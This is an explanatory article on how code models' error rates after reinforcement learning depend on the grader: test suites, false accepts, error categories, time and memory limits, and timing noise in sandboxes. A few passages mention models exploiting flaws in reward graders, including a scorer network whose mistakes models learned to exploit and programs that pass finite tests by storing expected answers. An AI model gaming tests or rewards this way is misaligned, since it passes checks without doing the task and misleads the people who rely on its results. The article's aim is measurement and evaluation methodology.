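# Error rates of code models after reinforcement learning: what counts as an error and how the grader changes the result

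## What an error rate for generated code measures

A code model is a language model that writes programs from a description of the task. Developers first train it to predict text, much of it existing code. Many then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes programs, a machine runs them, and training makes programs like the successful ones more likely. Papers on RL often report a fall in the error rate, for example from 60% of the model's programs being wrong before RL to 40% afterwards.

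An error rate for generated code depends on both the model and the *grader*. The grader is everything used to decide whether a program is correct: the step that extracts the code from the model's answer, the isolated environment in which it runs, the time and memory limits, the tests with their inputs and expected results, and the checker that compares outputs. Different graders can give different error rates for the same programs.

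### One problem, from prompt to error rate

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Problem 58 asks for a function `common` that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. The prompt is the function's first line and a short description. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the right answer is [2, 3].

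Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, looked at a program that ChatGPT wrote for this problem. Its logic comes down to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The grader first has to separate the program from anything else the model writes. Codex tended to keep writing functions after the one it needed, so Chen and colleagues stopped the model as soon as it began a new function, class or print statement. The grader then runs the program in a sandbox, an environment that keeps it away from the rest of the machine. Generated code is untrusted, and Chen and colleagues wanted to stop it from altering the host, reading sensitive data or sending data out over the network.

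Inside the sandbox, the grader calls `common` on the inputs in the test suite and compares the outputs with the expected results. Three of the tests come from HumanEval's examples for this problem. Given [4, 3, 2, 8] and an empty list, the program returns an empty list. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3], and given [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], it returns [2, 3, 4]. All three outputs are correct. The program also passes the remaining tests, so the grader records a pass.

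Checking a program's output sometimes takes more than an exact text comparison. One contest problem reproduced in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) asks for YES or NO in any mix of upper and lower case, so a checker that compared text exactly would fail a correct program for printing "yes". About a quarter of the contest problems collected in *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) needed a special comparison function, for instance because the order of the results did not matter.

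The verdict is all or nothing. A program that gets six tests right and the seventh wrong fails, exactly like one that crashes on its first line. To get from verdicts to a rate, the evaluator samples one or more programs for each problem, takes the share that pass, and averages over the problems. The result is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled program passes every test. The *strict error rate* is what remains:

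strict error rate = 1 − pass@1

It is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one test or never run. (The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples passes.)

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that their largest Codex model solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a benchmark of just these three, pass@1 would be 35.8% and the strict error rate 64.2%. Because the error rate is an average across problems, training that made the model ten times as likely to solve the hardest problem, from 0.005 to 0.05, would lower it by only 1.5 percentage points, while going from 0.17 to 0.5 on the middle problem would lower it by 11. On all 164 problems, the same model had a pass@1 of 28.8%, so its strict error rate was 71.2%.

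Not every published score converts this way. The paper that introduced APPS, another benchmark, also reported the share of individual tests passed, which gives credit to wrong programs. Chen and colleagues left that measure out. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of larger engineering tasks that awards partial credit. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, but this does not mean that 32.7% of its attempts failed.

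### Why tests replaced comparison with a reference

Before Codex, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing its text with a *reference solution*, a program already accepted as correct. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Such comparisons can misjudge code because a task has many correct programs, which can look very different, and because a small slip can ruin a program's result while changing almost none of its text. For example, a version of `common` that loops through the first list can be perfectly correct but share hardly any text with the version above.

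Chen and colleagues checked this by computing BLEU scores for Codex's HumanEval programs and plotting the passing and failing ones separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so a higher BLEU score was poor evidence of a working program. They argued for measuring functional correctness instead, which counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, small checks that each call the code on one input. Researchers working on translation between programming languages had already switched to this measure, and human developers decide whether to accept new code in roughly the same way. *SWE-RL*, a method for training models to repair software, still uses text comparison; its reward is based on similarity to the developers' own fix, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

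A wrong program can pass its tests, as the ChatGPT program above did. Its last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and a Python set does not keep order. Liu and colleagues ran it with [6, 8, 1] as both lists. The right answer is [1, 6, 8], but Python's standard interpreter gives [8, 1, 6] because it places small integers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight, which puts 8 first. The order happens to come out right for some values, such as 2, 3 and 4, and it did for HumanEval's inputs for this problem.

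More tests make this kind of luck rarer but can't eliminate it. `common` has to work for every pair of lists, and there are infinitely many. For any finite test suite, one can write a program that passes by storing the expected answers, returning them on exactly those inputs and returning nonsense on all others. A mathematical proof could show that a program is correct on every input, but as Liu and colleagues point out, proving arbitrary programs correct automatically is too hard to serve as a routine check. Benchmarks therefore rely on tests, and a strict error rate measures only failures on those tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

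### Reinforcement learning from test results

Tests can also supply the training signal. The loop has four steps:

1. Sample several programs for a problem from the current model.
2. Run each one through a grader.
3. Turn each verdict into a number, the reward.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that programs with a high reward become more probable and those with a low reward less so.

Training then moves on to the next batch of problems and repeats the loop with the slightly changed model.

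*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early example, distinguished four outcomes. A program that did not compile earned −1.0, one that crashed −0.6, one that ran but failed a test −0.3, and one that passed every test +1.0. A simpler rule from He and colleagues gives 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the pass rate. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that also learned to code from predefined test cases. Its developers chose not to score answers on reasoning tasks with a second neural network, because they had found that models in large-scale training learn to exploit such a scorer's mistakes. Tests also have flaws that a model can exploit. For example, ChatGPT's incorrect `common` would have earned the full reward under HumanEval's tests.

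The most common algorithm for step 4 in the work discussed here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each program by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of all programs sampled for the same problem, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of 16 programs pass, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, each passing program scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the learning signal weakens.

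A study of this kind uses a grader twice. Training rewards the model for passing the *reward grader*, and the *evaluation grader* produces the error rate that the paper reports. The two can be the same. For instance, a plot of average reward during training usually shows the pass rate under the reward grader. In that case, a falling error rate means that the model got better at passing this grader, which it can do without learning to write correct programs.

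The grader used in training can differ from the one used to measure errors. He et al. trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with each of two test suites, and then tested both resulting models on 105 problems from a separate benchmark. DeepSeek-AI likewise evaluated its model on outside benchmarks. Using a different grader gives better evidence than reusing the training grader, since a trick that works on one test suite may well fail on another. But both graders can still miss the same errors, for example if neither includes inputs large enough to expose a slow program.

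### The benchmarks

The evaluation grader usually comes with a public benchmark, a fixed set of problems with tests attached. Eight benchmarks appear repeatedly below. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) briefly describe several of them in *SWE-Bench Pro*.

- HumanEval: 164 hand-written Python functions, `common` among them.
- MBPP: about 1,000 crowd-sourced Python problems for entry-level programmers.
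- APPS: 10,000 problems from simple exercises to competition level, mostly solved by whole programs that read input and print output.
- CodeContests: about 13,600 competitive programming problems, with tests from the contest sites and extra ones that the makers generated by altering existing inputs.
- LiveCodeBench: contest problems with their release dates, so that an evaluator can pick ones newer than a model's training data.
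- VerilogEval: tasks in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, where a simulator compares the generated circuit's behaviour with a reference.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 reported issues from real Python projects, which human developers screened for fairness, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains; the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) blames flawed tests and models that had seen the answers in training.
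- SWE-Bench Pro: 1,865 longer tasks from 41 software projects, 731 of them public; OpenAI first recommended it as the successor and then, in July 2026, withdrew the recommendation after judging almost 30% of it broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

### Correct programs and passing programs

A grader can be wrong, so passing is not the same as being correct. He and colleagues treat a test suite as a classifier that, like a medical test, can make two kinds of mistake. A *false accept* is a wrong program that passes, like ChatGPT's `common`. A *false reject* is a correct program that fails, like the one that printed "yes". Many papers call these false positives and false negatives.

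Take 100 generated programs, of which 20 are correct and 80 wrong, and suppose the grader sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 19 (correct accept) | 1 (false reject) | 20 |
| Wrong program | 8 (false accept) | 72 (correct reject) | 80 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The strict error rate is 73%, although 80% of the programs are wrong. An ordinary evaluation produces only the table's bottom row, and filling in the rest requires a more trusted grader. For this, He and colleagues used the contest sites' official tests or verdicts. Pigott starts from programs whose status is known in advance. The grader must give the reference solution full marks and the untouched project zero, and in nearly half the tasks it must also classify further patches correctly.

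Three ratios describe the quality of the grader in the table.

- *Recall* is the share of correct programs that pass: 19 of 20, or 95%.
- *Precision* is the share of passing programs that are correct: 19 of 27, or about 70%.
- The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong programs that pass: 8 of 80, or 10%.

The false-accept rate is easily confused with the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Both have the 8 false accepts as the numerator, but the first divides them by all the wrong programs and the second by all the passing ones, giving 10% and 30% here.

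Precision also depends on the model being graded, even when the false-accept rate stays the same. Suppose a better model writes 100 programs, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and the same grader makes mistakes at the same rates. It passes 76 of the correct programs and 2 of the wrong ones. The false-accept rate is still 10%, but only 2 of the 78 passing programs are wrong, or 2.6%, so precision rises from 70% to 97%. This effect probably explains part of a gap that He and colleagues measured. Their test suite had an average precision of 79% on programs from a small 7-billion-parameter model and 93% on programs from the stronger GPT-4o. A precision figure measured on one model's programs doesn't carry over to another model's, or to the same model's after RL.

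Published labels don't always make clear which of the two ratios a paper reports. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* gives a "false positive rate" of 4% for CodeContests. The researchers took 50 problems that their model had solved according to the tests, read one passing solution for each, and counted the wrong ones, so the 4% is one minus precision. The false-accept rate could be higher or lower, and calculating it also requires the number of wrong programs that the tests rejected.

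## Sorting failed programs into kinds of error

A strict error rate counts every failed program the same way, but many RL papers also sort the failures into kinds. Some do this to show what the model gets wrong, and others to give a higher reward to programs that fail at a later stage. Papers can use the same names for these kinds but define them differently, and sometimes the order of the tests decides which label a program gets.

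### Where a program can fail

The grader usually finds the program in the model's answer by looking for a format that the prompt sets. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains models to revise their code after seeing test results, and asks for the code between triple backticks. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) rewards programs for speed as well as correctness, and asks for a JSON record with the program in a named field. If the backticks or the field are missing, the grader has nothing to run, even if the answer contains a correct program.

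Once the grader has the code, it checks that the code parses, meaning that it follows the language's grammar. For Python, it can use Python's own parser, which either accepts the whole program or reports a syntax error. C++ and Java programs also have to compile, and the compiler rejects other errors too, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Python raises an error for such a call only when the program reaches it.

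Even a syntax check can be strict or lenient. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) uses a strict parser for evaluation but a tolerant one for part of its training reward. That part equals the share of the program's statements and blocks, weighted by length, that contain no syntax error. A program with a syntax error in one line can therefore earn some of the syntax reward in training but count as invalid in evaluation.

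A program that parses can still crash. A Python program usually crashes by raising an exception, for example when it tries to read the third element of a two-element list. The grader can read the type of exception from the error message. If the operating system kills the program instead, the grader can tell from the exit status, a number that a process returns when it ends.

The grader times each test and kills the program if it exceeds the limit. Memory limits work in much the same way. Gehring and colleagues describe a model that had to find the largest remainder of *a* divided by *b*, with both numbers in a given range. Its first program printed 13 for one range where the answer was 12. Its second tried every possible *b*, which would have taken about two minutes for the widest range, so the grader reported that execution took too long. The third used a shortcut and passed.

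The remaining programs run to the end within the limits. The grader compares their output with the expected result and counts any mismatch as a wrong answer. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, put programs that print nothing in a separate category. One of their examples reads a number, doubles it and discards the result. Most other schemes count this as a wrong answer, along with a program that prints "Result: 10" where the test expects "10".

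### Five published schemes

The table compares five schemes from papers on RL for code. It leaves out the class for programs that pass.

| Scheme | Kinds of failure | Where a timeout goes | Where an answer without code goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL (2022) | compile error, runtime error, failed test | runtime error | no class |
| RLTF (2023) | error (with sub-errors), failure | error | no class |
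| RLEF (2024) | wrong answer, exception, timeout, out of memory | its own class | a separate penalty |
| RLPF (2026) | no code, no compilation, no successful run, wrong output | probably no successful run | its own class |
| DHRCL (2026) | syntax error, runtime error, timeout, wrong answer | its own class | no class |

CodeRL's rewards, described earlier, run from −1.0 for a compile error to +1.0 for a pass. Le and colleagues define a runtime error as a program that cannot be executed with the unit tests. The definition doesn't mention time, but one of their examples shows that it includes timeouts. In that example, a program finds the greatest common divisor of two factorials by first computing both factorials in full. The logic is right, but the program times out on very large inputs, and the paper describes this as a runtime error.

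The four definitions have no class for an answer without code. An empty file is valid Python, so a grader that followed the definitions literally would count it as a failed test and score it −0.3, which is higher than the −1.0 for a nearly finished program with one missing bracket.

*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps CodeRL's rewards but sorts programs into three main groups: error, failure and pass. An error is a program that doesn't compile or that stops abnormally, and a failure is one that runs but doesn't pass every test. The paper divides errors into thirteen named sub-errors, including timeouts and missing packages, and uses these to decide which part of the program to penalise. An index error brings an extra penalty only on the line that caused it, while a timeout brings one on the whole program because the cause usually lies in the overall method. Wrong indentation brings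 no extra penalty because its cause is hard to locate. The paper's definition of a failure also mentions unmet performance requirements, so a reader who saw only that definition might think timeouts were failures rather than errors.

RLEF attaches its labels to failing tests, so one program can have several. The labels serve as feedback for the model, which gets the input that failed and a description of what went wrong, then tries again, for up to three attempts in all. They don't affect the reward, which is −1 if the final program fails any test for any reason. Gehring and colleagues also deduct 0.2 for a response that contains no valid code, because in early experiments models sometimes produced invalid code before their last attempt.

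In RLPF, the order of the kinds of error matters most. An answer without code gets a reward of −0.05, a program that doesn't compile gets 0, one that doesn't run successfully gets 0.05, one with wrong output gets 0.10, and every correct program gets at least 0.15. Most early attempts at hard tasks fail, but the small differences between these rewards can still give GRPO something to compare when no program in a group is correct. The four definitions leave unclear where timeouts belong, but for the untrained model, one count in the paper lists 6 timeouts and another lists 6 run failures, so these are probably the same programs.

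Wang and colleagues give the most explicit rule for programs that fit several kinds of error. They go through the categories in a fixed order (syntax error, runtime error, timeout, wrong answer, accepted) and assign each program to the first that applies, so each program counts once and the shares add up to 100%. The shares depend on the order chosen, since a program that crashes on one test and returns wrong answers on nineteen others counts as a runtime error. The list has no category for programs that run out of memory, although the paper's separate measure of successful execution treats them as failures.

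### One program with three faults

Suppose a task asks for the largest product of two numbers at different positions in a list. If the list has only one number, the function should return that number. A model writes this:

```python
def best_product(nums):
    rest = list(nums)
    ordered = []
    while rest:
        ordered.append(max(rest))
        rest.remove(max(rest))
    return ordered[0] * ordered[1]
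```

The function sorts the list by repeatedly picking out the largest number left, and then multiplies the first two. For [3, 5, 2] it correctly returns 15. It has three faults, and each needs a different test to expose it:

- For [7], `ordered` has only one element, so asking for a second one raises an exception. The right answer is 7.
- For a list of 100,000 positive numbers, the loop goes through the remaining numbers again and again, which takes billions of steps. With a limit of ten seconds, the program times out.
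- For [−5, −4, 1], it multiplies 1 by −4 and returns −4. The right answer is 20, from the two negative numbers.

A grader that stops at the first failure sees only one of these faults, and the order of the tests decides which.

| How the grader works | Label | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first failure, [7] comes first | runtime error | fail |
| Stops at the first failure, the long list comes first | timeout | fail |
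| Stops at the first failure, [−5, −4, 1] comes first | wrong answer | fail |
| Runs all tests and applies DHRCL's order | runtime error | fail |
| Runs all tests and labels each one, as in RLEF | exception, timeout and wrong answer | fail |

The strict verdict is the same in every row because one failed test is enough to fail the program. The program would pass only if the suite contained none of the three revealing tests.

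DHRCL's rule makes the label independent of the test order only if the grader runs all the tests. A grader that stops at the first failure has only that failure to classify, so the label can depend on which test ran first. Stopping early can save a lot of time, however. With twenty tests and a limit of ten seconds each, a program that hangs on every input takes 200 seconds to grade in full and 10 seconds if the grader stops at the first failure.

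The error label can also affect training by changing the reward. Suppose a grader stopped at the first failed test. Under CodeRL's rewards, `best_product` would get −0.6 if that test used the one-element list or the long list, and −0.3 if it used the negative numbers. Under RLPF's rewards, it would get 0.05 or 0.10, respectively. If the reward were 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the program would get 0 regardless of test order.

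Suppose that after some training the model handles one-element lists correctly but the other two faults remain. If the long list is the next test, the label changes from runtime error to timeout. A chart of error types would show fewer crashes, but the strict error rate would be unchanged. Similarly, Liu and colleagues suggest that timeouts rose slightly after RLTF training because the model had fixed other errors, so more programs ran long enough to hit the time limit.

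### What "error" can mean

In some papers an error is any failed program. In others it is only an execution failure, meaning a program that doesn't parse or compile, crashes, or exceeds a limit. It can also mean just an exception. The difference is large, as the results of Wang and colleagues for the open model Qwen3-8B before their training show. Averaged over six benchmarks, its programs fell into these groups:

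| Outcome | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 8.0% |
| Runtime error | 9.7% |
| Timeout | 4.8% |
| Wrong answer | 32.7% |
| Accepted | 44.8% |

The error rate is 55.2% if every failure counts, 22.5% if only execution failures count, and 9.7% if only runtime errors count. RLTF uses "error" roughly in the second sense, so its error rate could fall without any change in the share of programs that pass.

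To find out which sense a paper uses, a reader has to look in the methods section for a few details:

- whether wrong answers count as errors;
- where timeouts, memory failures and answers without code go;
- whether a percentage refers to all programs, to failed programs or to failing tests;
- whether the grader runs every test, and which label takes priority if a program fails in several ways.

Wrong answers make up 32.7% of all programs in the table and 59% of the failed programs. The 59% is close to the figure of about 60% that Sijwali and Saha report for wrong output, which is also a share of failed programs. Comparing their figure with the 32.7% would make the two results look very different.

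Counts can differ even within one paper. Wang and colleagues also report that 88.1% of the same model's programs were syntactically valid, which would leave 11.9% with syntax errors, compared with 8.0% in the breakdown. The two figures may come from different ways of averaging.

RLPF contains a larger discrepancy. Jing and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-32B on 306 tasks, and it solved 34. In one count, 225 programs failed during compilation or execution and 6 timed out, which leaves 41 others. A second count has 266 compile failures and 6 run failures. With the 34 correct programs, these add up to 306, so none are counted as wrong outputs, although the paper describes programs that ran and gave wrong results. Since 266 is 225 plus 41, the second count probably includes the 41 other programs as compile failures. Compile failures make up 87% of the model's programs in the second count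 and at most 74% in the first.

### Which kinds of error dominate

Wrong answers are the largest group of Python failures in most of the 2026 studies. They account for 59% of the failures in the Qwen3-8B results above, ahead of runtime errors (18%), syntax errors (14%) and timeouts (9%). Sijwali and Saha report roughly 60% wrong output, 25% no output, 8% timeouts, 5% crashes and 2% memory errors on contest-style problems from a version of APPS. If programs with no output were counted as wrong answers, that group would make up about 85%.

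But their list leaves out syntax errors, which were common. The same study reports how often three open models of similar size wrote valid Python and how often they passed all tests. A program that doesn't parse can't pass, so these two rates give the share of each model's failures that were syntax errors.

| Model | Valid syntax | Passes all tests | Syntax errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
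| DeepSeek-6.7B | 83.4% | 14.3% | 19% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 48.9% | 7.6% | 55% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 20.2% | 1.3% | 81% |

For StarCoder2, wrong output must have been far below 60% of all failures. The published shares probably describe only the programs that parsed successfully. In the table, the most common kind of error also depends heavily on the model, even for the same language and type of problem.

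Jing and colleagues found a very different pattern, in which compile failures were by far the most common error. Of their 306 test tasks, 163 were in C++ and only 31 in Python; the rest were in C, CUDA (a language for graphics processors), Go and Java. The language probably explains part of this pattern. Jing and colleagues list missing imports and wrong function signatures among the common causes of failure. These mistakes usually stop a C++ program from compiling, but a Python program with a missing import still parses and crashes only when it reaches the missing name, so the same mistake would count as a runtime error. The tasks also differed, because the model had to return a complete replacement for an existing source file, and it sometimes returned only the body of a function. No study here tested the same model on the same tasks in several languages, so the effect of the language alone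 is unclear.

There is less evidence on how errors vary with problem difficulty. The Qwen3-8B averages give each of the six benchmarks equal weight, but the model failed on only 9.0% of its attempts at HumanEval and on 83.8% at CodeElo, a set of contest problems. HumanEval and a version of it with more tests together contribute about 6% of the failures in the average, so the breakdown almost entirely describes mistakes on harder problems. Le and colleagues reported the three difficulty levels of APPS separately. With their RL method, compile errors fell more on the interview and competition problems, while the share of passing programs rose most on the introductory ones. Getting a program to compile therefore did less to make it correct on the harder problems.

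They also ran 200 programs per problem on two sets of tests, the few examples in the problem description and the fuller hidden tests. The shares of the four outcomes differed considerably between the two sets.

In CodeRL's output, more than 90% of compile errors were plain syntax mistakes, while wrong indentation made up about 5% and misplaced tabs about 4%. The most frequent runtime errors involved bad list indices, unsuitable values and mismatched data types. Many of these occurred while the program was still reading its input.

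### Failures that may not be the program's fault

Some programs fail because of the conditions under which the model wrote them or the grader ran them. These failures count towards the strict error rate unless the evaluator removes them.

Some programs fail because the model's answer reached a length limit and was cut off. A program that stops in the middle of a line usually counts as a syntax error, but if the answer was supposed to be a JSON record, the grader may find no code at all. RLTF's grader detects unfinished code and penalises the whole program instead of the last line. Wang and colleagues allow 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer, partly to make truncation rarer. Jing and colleagues allowed only 768 during training, even though they asked for complete files.

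Truncated programs arguably should count as errors, because the user gets nothing that works and the model could have written less. But counting them makes the error rate depend on the length limit, which has little to do with programming. A model that learns to give shorter answers will have a lower error rate even if its code is no better. It seems best to count these programs but also report the length limit and how many answers reached it.

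Missing libraries are harder to classify. RLTF counts importing a package that the grader doesn't have as an error, but the program might work on another machine, in which case the verdict is a false reject. Whether the verdict is fair depends mainly on what the prompt specified. The RLPF prompt lists the external libraries that the program may use, so a program that uses a different one has broken a stated rule. If the prompt has no such list, importing a missing package is weak evidence of bad programming, because the model wasn't told what the grader has installed.

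The grader itself can also fail. When Liu and colleagues used the public test code for APPS, some generated programs caused a segmentation fault, a crash that happens when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Python's normal exception handling can't catch this crash, so the grader got stuck and couldn't process any more programs. The researchers solved the problem by running each test in a separate process.

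This example shows why dropping every program without a verdict is risky. The program that caused the crash was faulty, and leaving it out would understate the model's error rate. The programs waiting behind it did not cause the crash, and the evaluator should run them again. It is safer to remove bad problems before the model has written anything, because that decision can't depend on how well the model did. Gehring and colleagues discarded 669 of 13,328 training problems for lacking either public tests or private tests.

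Programs that still have no verdict after a second run can shift the error rate by several percentage points, depending on how the evaluator counts them. If 500 of 1,000 programs pass, 440 fail and 60 have no verdict, counting the 60 as failures gives an error rate of 50%, and leaving them out gives 46.8%. If all 60 were correct, the rate would be 44%. An evaluator who reports the 60 separately lets readers calculate all three rates.

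## Time limits, memory limits and the machine that runs the code

A timeout is the least stable verdict a grader can give. A program that returns a wrong answer on some input will nearly always return it again on the next run, but whether it finishes in time also depends on the time limit, the input size, the language, the hardware and the machine's other work. An evaluator can therefore get a different error rate from the same programs by changing the time limit or the hardware.

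Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, applied eight time limits to the same set of programs, which a 7-billion-parameter model had written for LiveCodeBench after ordinary RL. The strict error rate was 55.8% with a limit of ten seconds per test, 59.9% with one second and 69.4% with a tenth of a second.

Papers set their time limits differently. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains a model that writes code against one that writes tests, uses a flat 10 seconds. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) allows three times the running time of the reference solution, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. A program almost twenty times slower than the reference therefore meets the limit if the reference takes half a second, but one four times slower exceeds it if the reference takes six seconds. *Verifier-Grounded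 Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes graders that check a proof of the program's correctness. They allow 30 seconds for Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and 90 seconds for Nagini, a checker for Python, because Nagini takes longer to translate the program and start up. If the checker runs out of time, the grader reports a failed verification, even though the proof may be correct.

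### Endless loops, slow algorithms and busy machines

The label "timeout" covers three different situations. The program may be stuck in an endless loop, which is clearly a bug. It may be a sound program that normally finishes well within the limit but was delayed by other jobs using the processor, which is clearly a false reject. Or it may use a correct algorithm that is too slow for the limit, which is harder to judge.

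No time limit can distinguish an endless loop from a program that needs a little longer, and no general method can do so from the code, but a much longer limit settles many cases. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) reran programs that had exceeded a limit and gave them 100 times as long. In one group of 104 programs, 36 then passed every test, 3 gave a wrong answer, 9 ran out of memory, 51 were still running at the new limit and 5 ended in some other way. Across 18 such groups, between 16% and 40% of the programs passed, and usually about half were still unfinished.

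For the programs that still hadn't finished or had crashed, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the logic was sound. Across both steps, they reclassified 5% to 32% of the original failures as programs with a bug. Most timeouts in this study therefore seem to come from programs with sound logic that run too slowly, though for many programs this conclusion depends on the language model's judgment.

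A grader with both time and memory limits reports whichever one a program exceeds first, so raising the time limit can turn timeouts into memory failures. This happened in 5% to 14% of the reruns. Memory use usually varies less between runs than running time, because other jobs don't add to it, but the verdict still depends on the memory limit. Chambon and colleagues allow 1 GB, while one set-up in Zheng and colleagues allows between 1 and 8 GB.

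A slow algorithm and a sound program that was delayed by a busy machine will both pass a rerun with a longer time limit. Distinguishing them requires a rerun at the original limit on a machine that isn't busy.

### Why slow programs pass easy tests

A slow algorithm times out only if some test makes it slow, and large random inputs may not be enough. He and colleagues give the example of a tree with *n* nodes, where an edge of some length joins each node to its parent. The task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. The obvious program starts at each node and walks up:

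```python
total = 0
for node in range(n):
    while node != root:
        total += length[node]
        node = parent[node]
```

The number of steps is *n* times the average depth of a node. In a random tree, depth grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With 100,000 nodes, a typical node is roughly a dozen steps from the root, so the program takes a little over a million steps and finishes quickly.

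A chain is a tree in which every node except the last has exactly one child. Its nodes lie 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99,999 steps from the root, which adds up to about five billion steps. At ten million steps a second, a plausible speed for Python, that takes more than eight minutes. If a C++ version ran fifty times faster, it would need about ten seconds and might or might not meet a ten-second limit. A better program starts at the root and works downwards, adding one to each parent's distance to get the child's. It needs about 100,000 steps for either tree.

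The same thing happened with a program that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for a real contest problem. The input is a row of up to 100,000 heights, and the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. The program tries every starting point separately. It passed even large random tests, because walks on random heights end almost at once, but it timed out on steadily falling heights, where every walk continues to the end of the row.

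In a study by He and colleagues, 30.0% of the incorrect programs written by three language models failed by timing out, compared with 14.9% of those written by humans. The researchers suggest that less skilled programmers are more likely to write code that works but is inefficient. The comparison is rough because the human programs came from a different set of problems.

He et al. also report that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests are correct in their logic but too slow for the human-written tests. The AlphaCode researchers report that only 4% of the programs passing the same tests are wrong, so their figure must leave out the slow ones. How reliable the CodeContests tests look depends largely on whether slow programs count as wrong.

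The size of the test inputs matters in training too. Zheng and colleagues compared training on CodeContests with training on CodeContestsPlus, a version with fewer tests but a much wider range of input sizes. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, 28.9% of programs exceeded a time or memory limit after training on the original tests, and 15.8% after training on the new ones.

Fewer timeouts don't necessarily mean fewer errors, though. The same researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with different reward graders, including one that used only tests with short inputs (below 1,000 characters) and one that used all the tests. On hard problems, training with all the tests halved the share of programs that exceeded a limit, from 17.3% to 8.7%, but wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5% to 49.0%, because the model had learned to attempt faster algorithms and often got them wrong. Overall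 pass@1 was about 62% with both graders.

### How much the machine matters

Chambon and colleagues wanted to reward fast programs, so they needed reliable running times. They first ran the generated code in a local sandbox on the same machines as the model. When they retimed the same programs on the same tests, each program's rank among a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. A program faster than 70% of the human solutions in one run could easily be slower than most of them in the next.

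They then moved execution to an isolated service on separate machines. To show the difference, they graded identical programs in both places with a limit of 0.1 seconds per test:

| Model that wrote the programs | Pass rate, isolated service | Pass rate, local sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, baseline | 0.84% | 17.91% |
| 32B, trained for speed | 0.57% | 18.71% |
| 7B, baseline | 0.28% | 14.09% |
| 7B, trained for speed | 0.56% | 11.20% |

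The local sandbox recorded much shorter times, perhaps partly because its clock started only after start-up and compilation. It also ranked the two models in the opposite order at both sizes. A tenth of a second is an extreme limit. At ten seconds, the two systems gave similar pass rates because almost all correct programs had plenty of time.

Timing noise affects the result only when a program's running time is close to the limit. If the machine adds a delay of 50 milliseconds, a program that normally takes 80 milliseconds will fail a limit of 0.1 seconds but still pass a limit of ten seconds. The safest limit is therefore one that few programs come close to. Chambon and colleagues found few running times between two and ten seconds on LiveCodeBench, so the exact choice of limit within that range makes little difference.

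The number of tests also matters, because a single timeout fails the whole program. Suppose each test independently has a 0.1% chance of a random delay that causes a timeout. With 35 tests, about the average for LiveCodeBench, a correct program fails 3.4% of the time. With 122 tests, the average number of large-input tests per problem in the new benchmark described below, it fails 11.5% of the time. Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but on an unreliable machine it also rejects more correct ones.

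Timings drifted even on the isolated service. Correcting for the drift raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. *AutoVecCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that processes several numbers at once, takes other precautions. Its sandbox gives each task its own processor core, checks correctness before measuring speed, and averages the speed over three runs.

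Sometimes the sandbox stops responding. The system in *Code-A1* retries up to five times, waiting a minute between attempts, and then gives the program a reward of zero. This is harmless if the outage affects every program sampled for a problem, because a group with identical rewards provides no training signal in GRPO. If the outage affects only one program in a group where others passed, GRPO will penalize a program that may have been correct.

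### Measuring speed separately from correctness

For their main experiments, Chambon and colleagues built a benchmark called DMC-Optim from the CodeContests problems, with two kinds of additional tests. Correctness tests use edge cases and small inputs to catch wrong programs, and optimization tests use large inputs to separate fast programs from slow ones. Correct human solutions ran in 0.088 seconds on average on the original tests, which was far too short to compare their speed.

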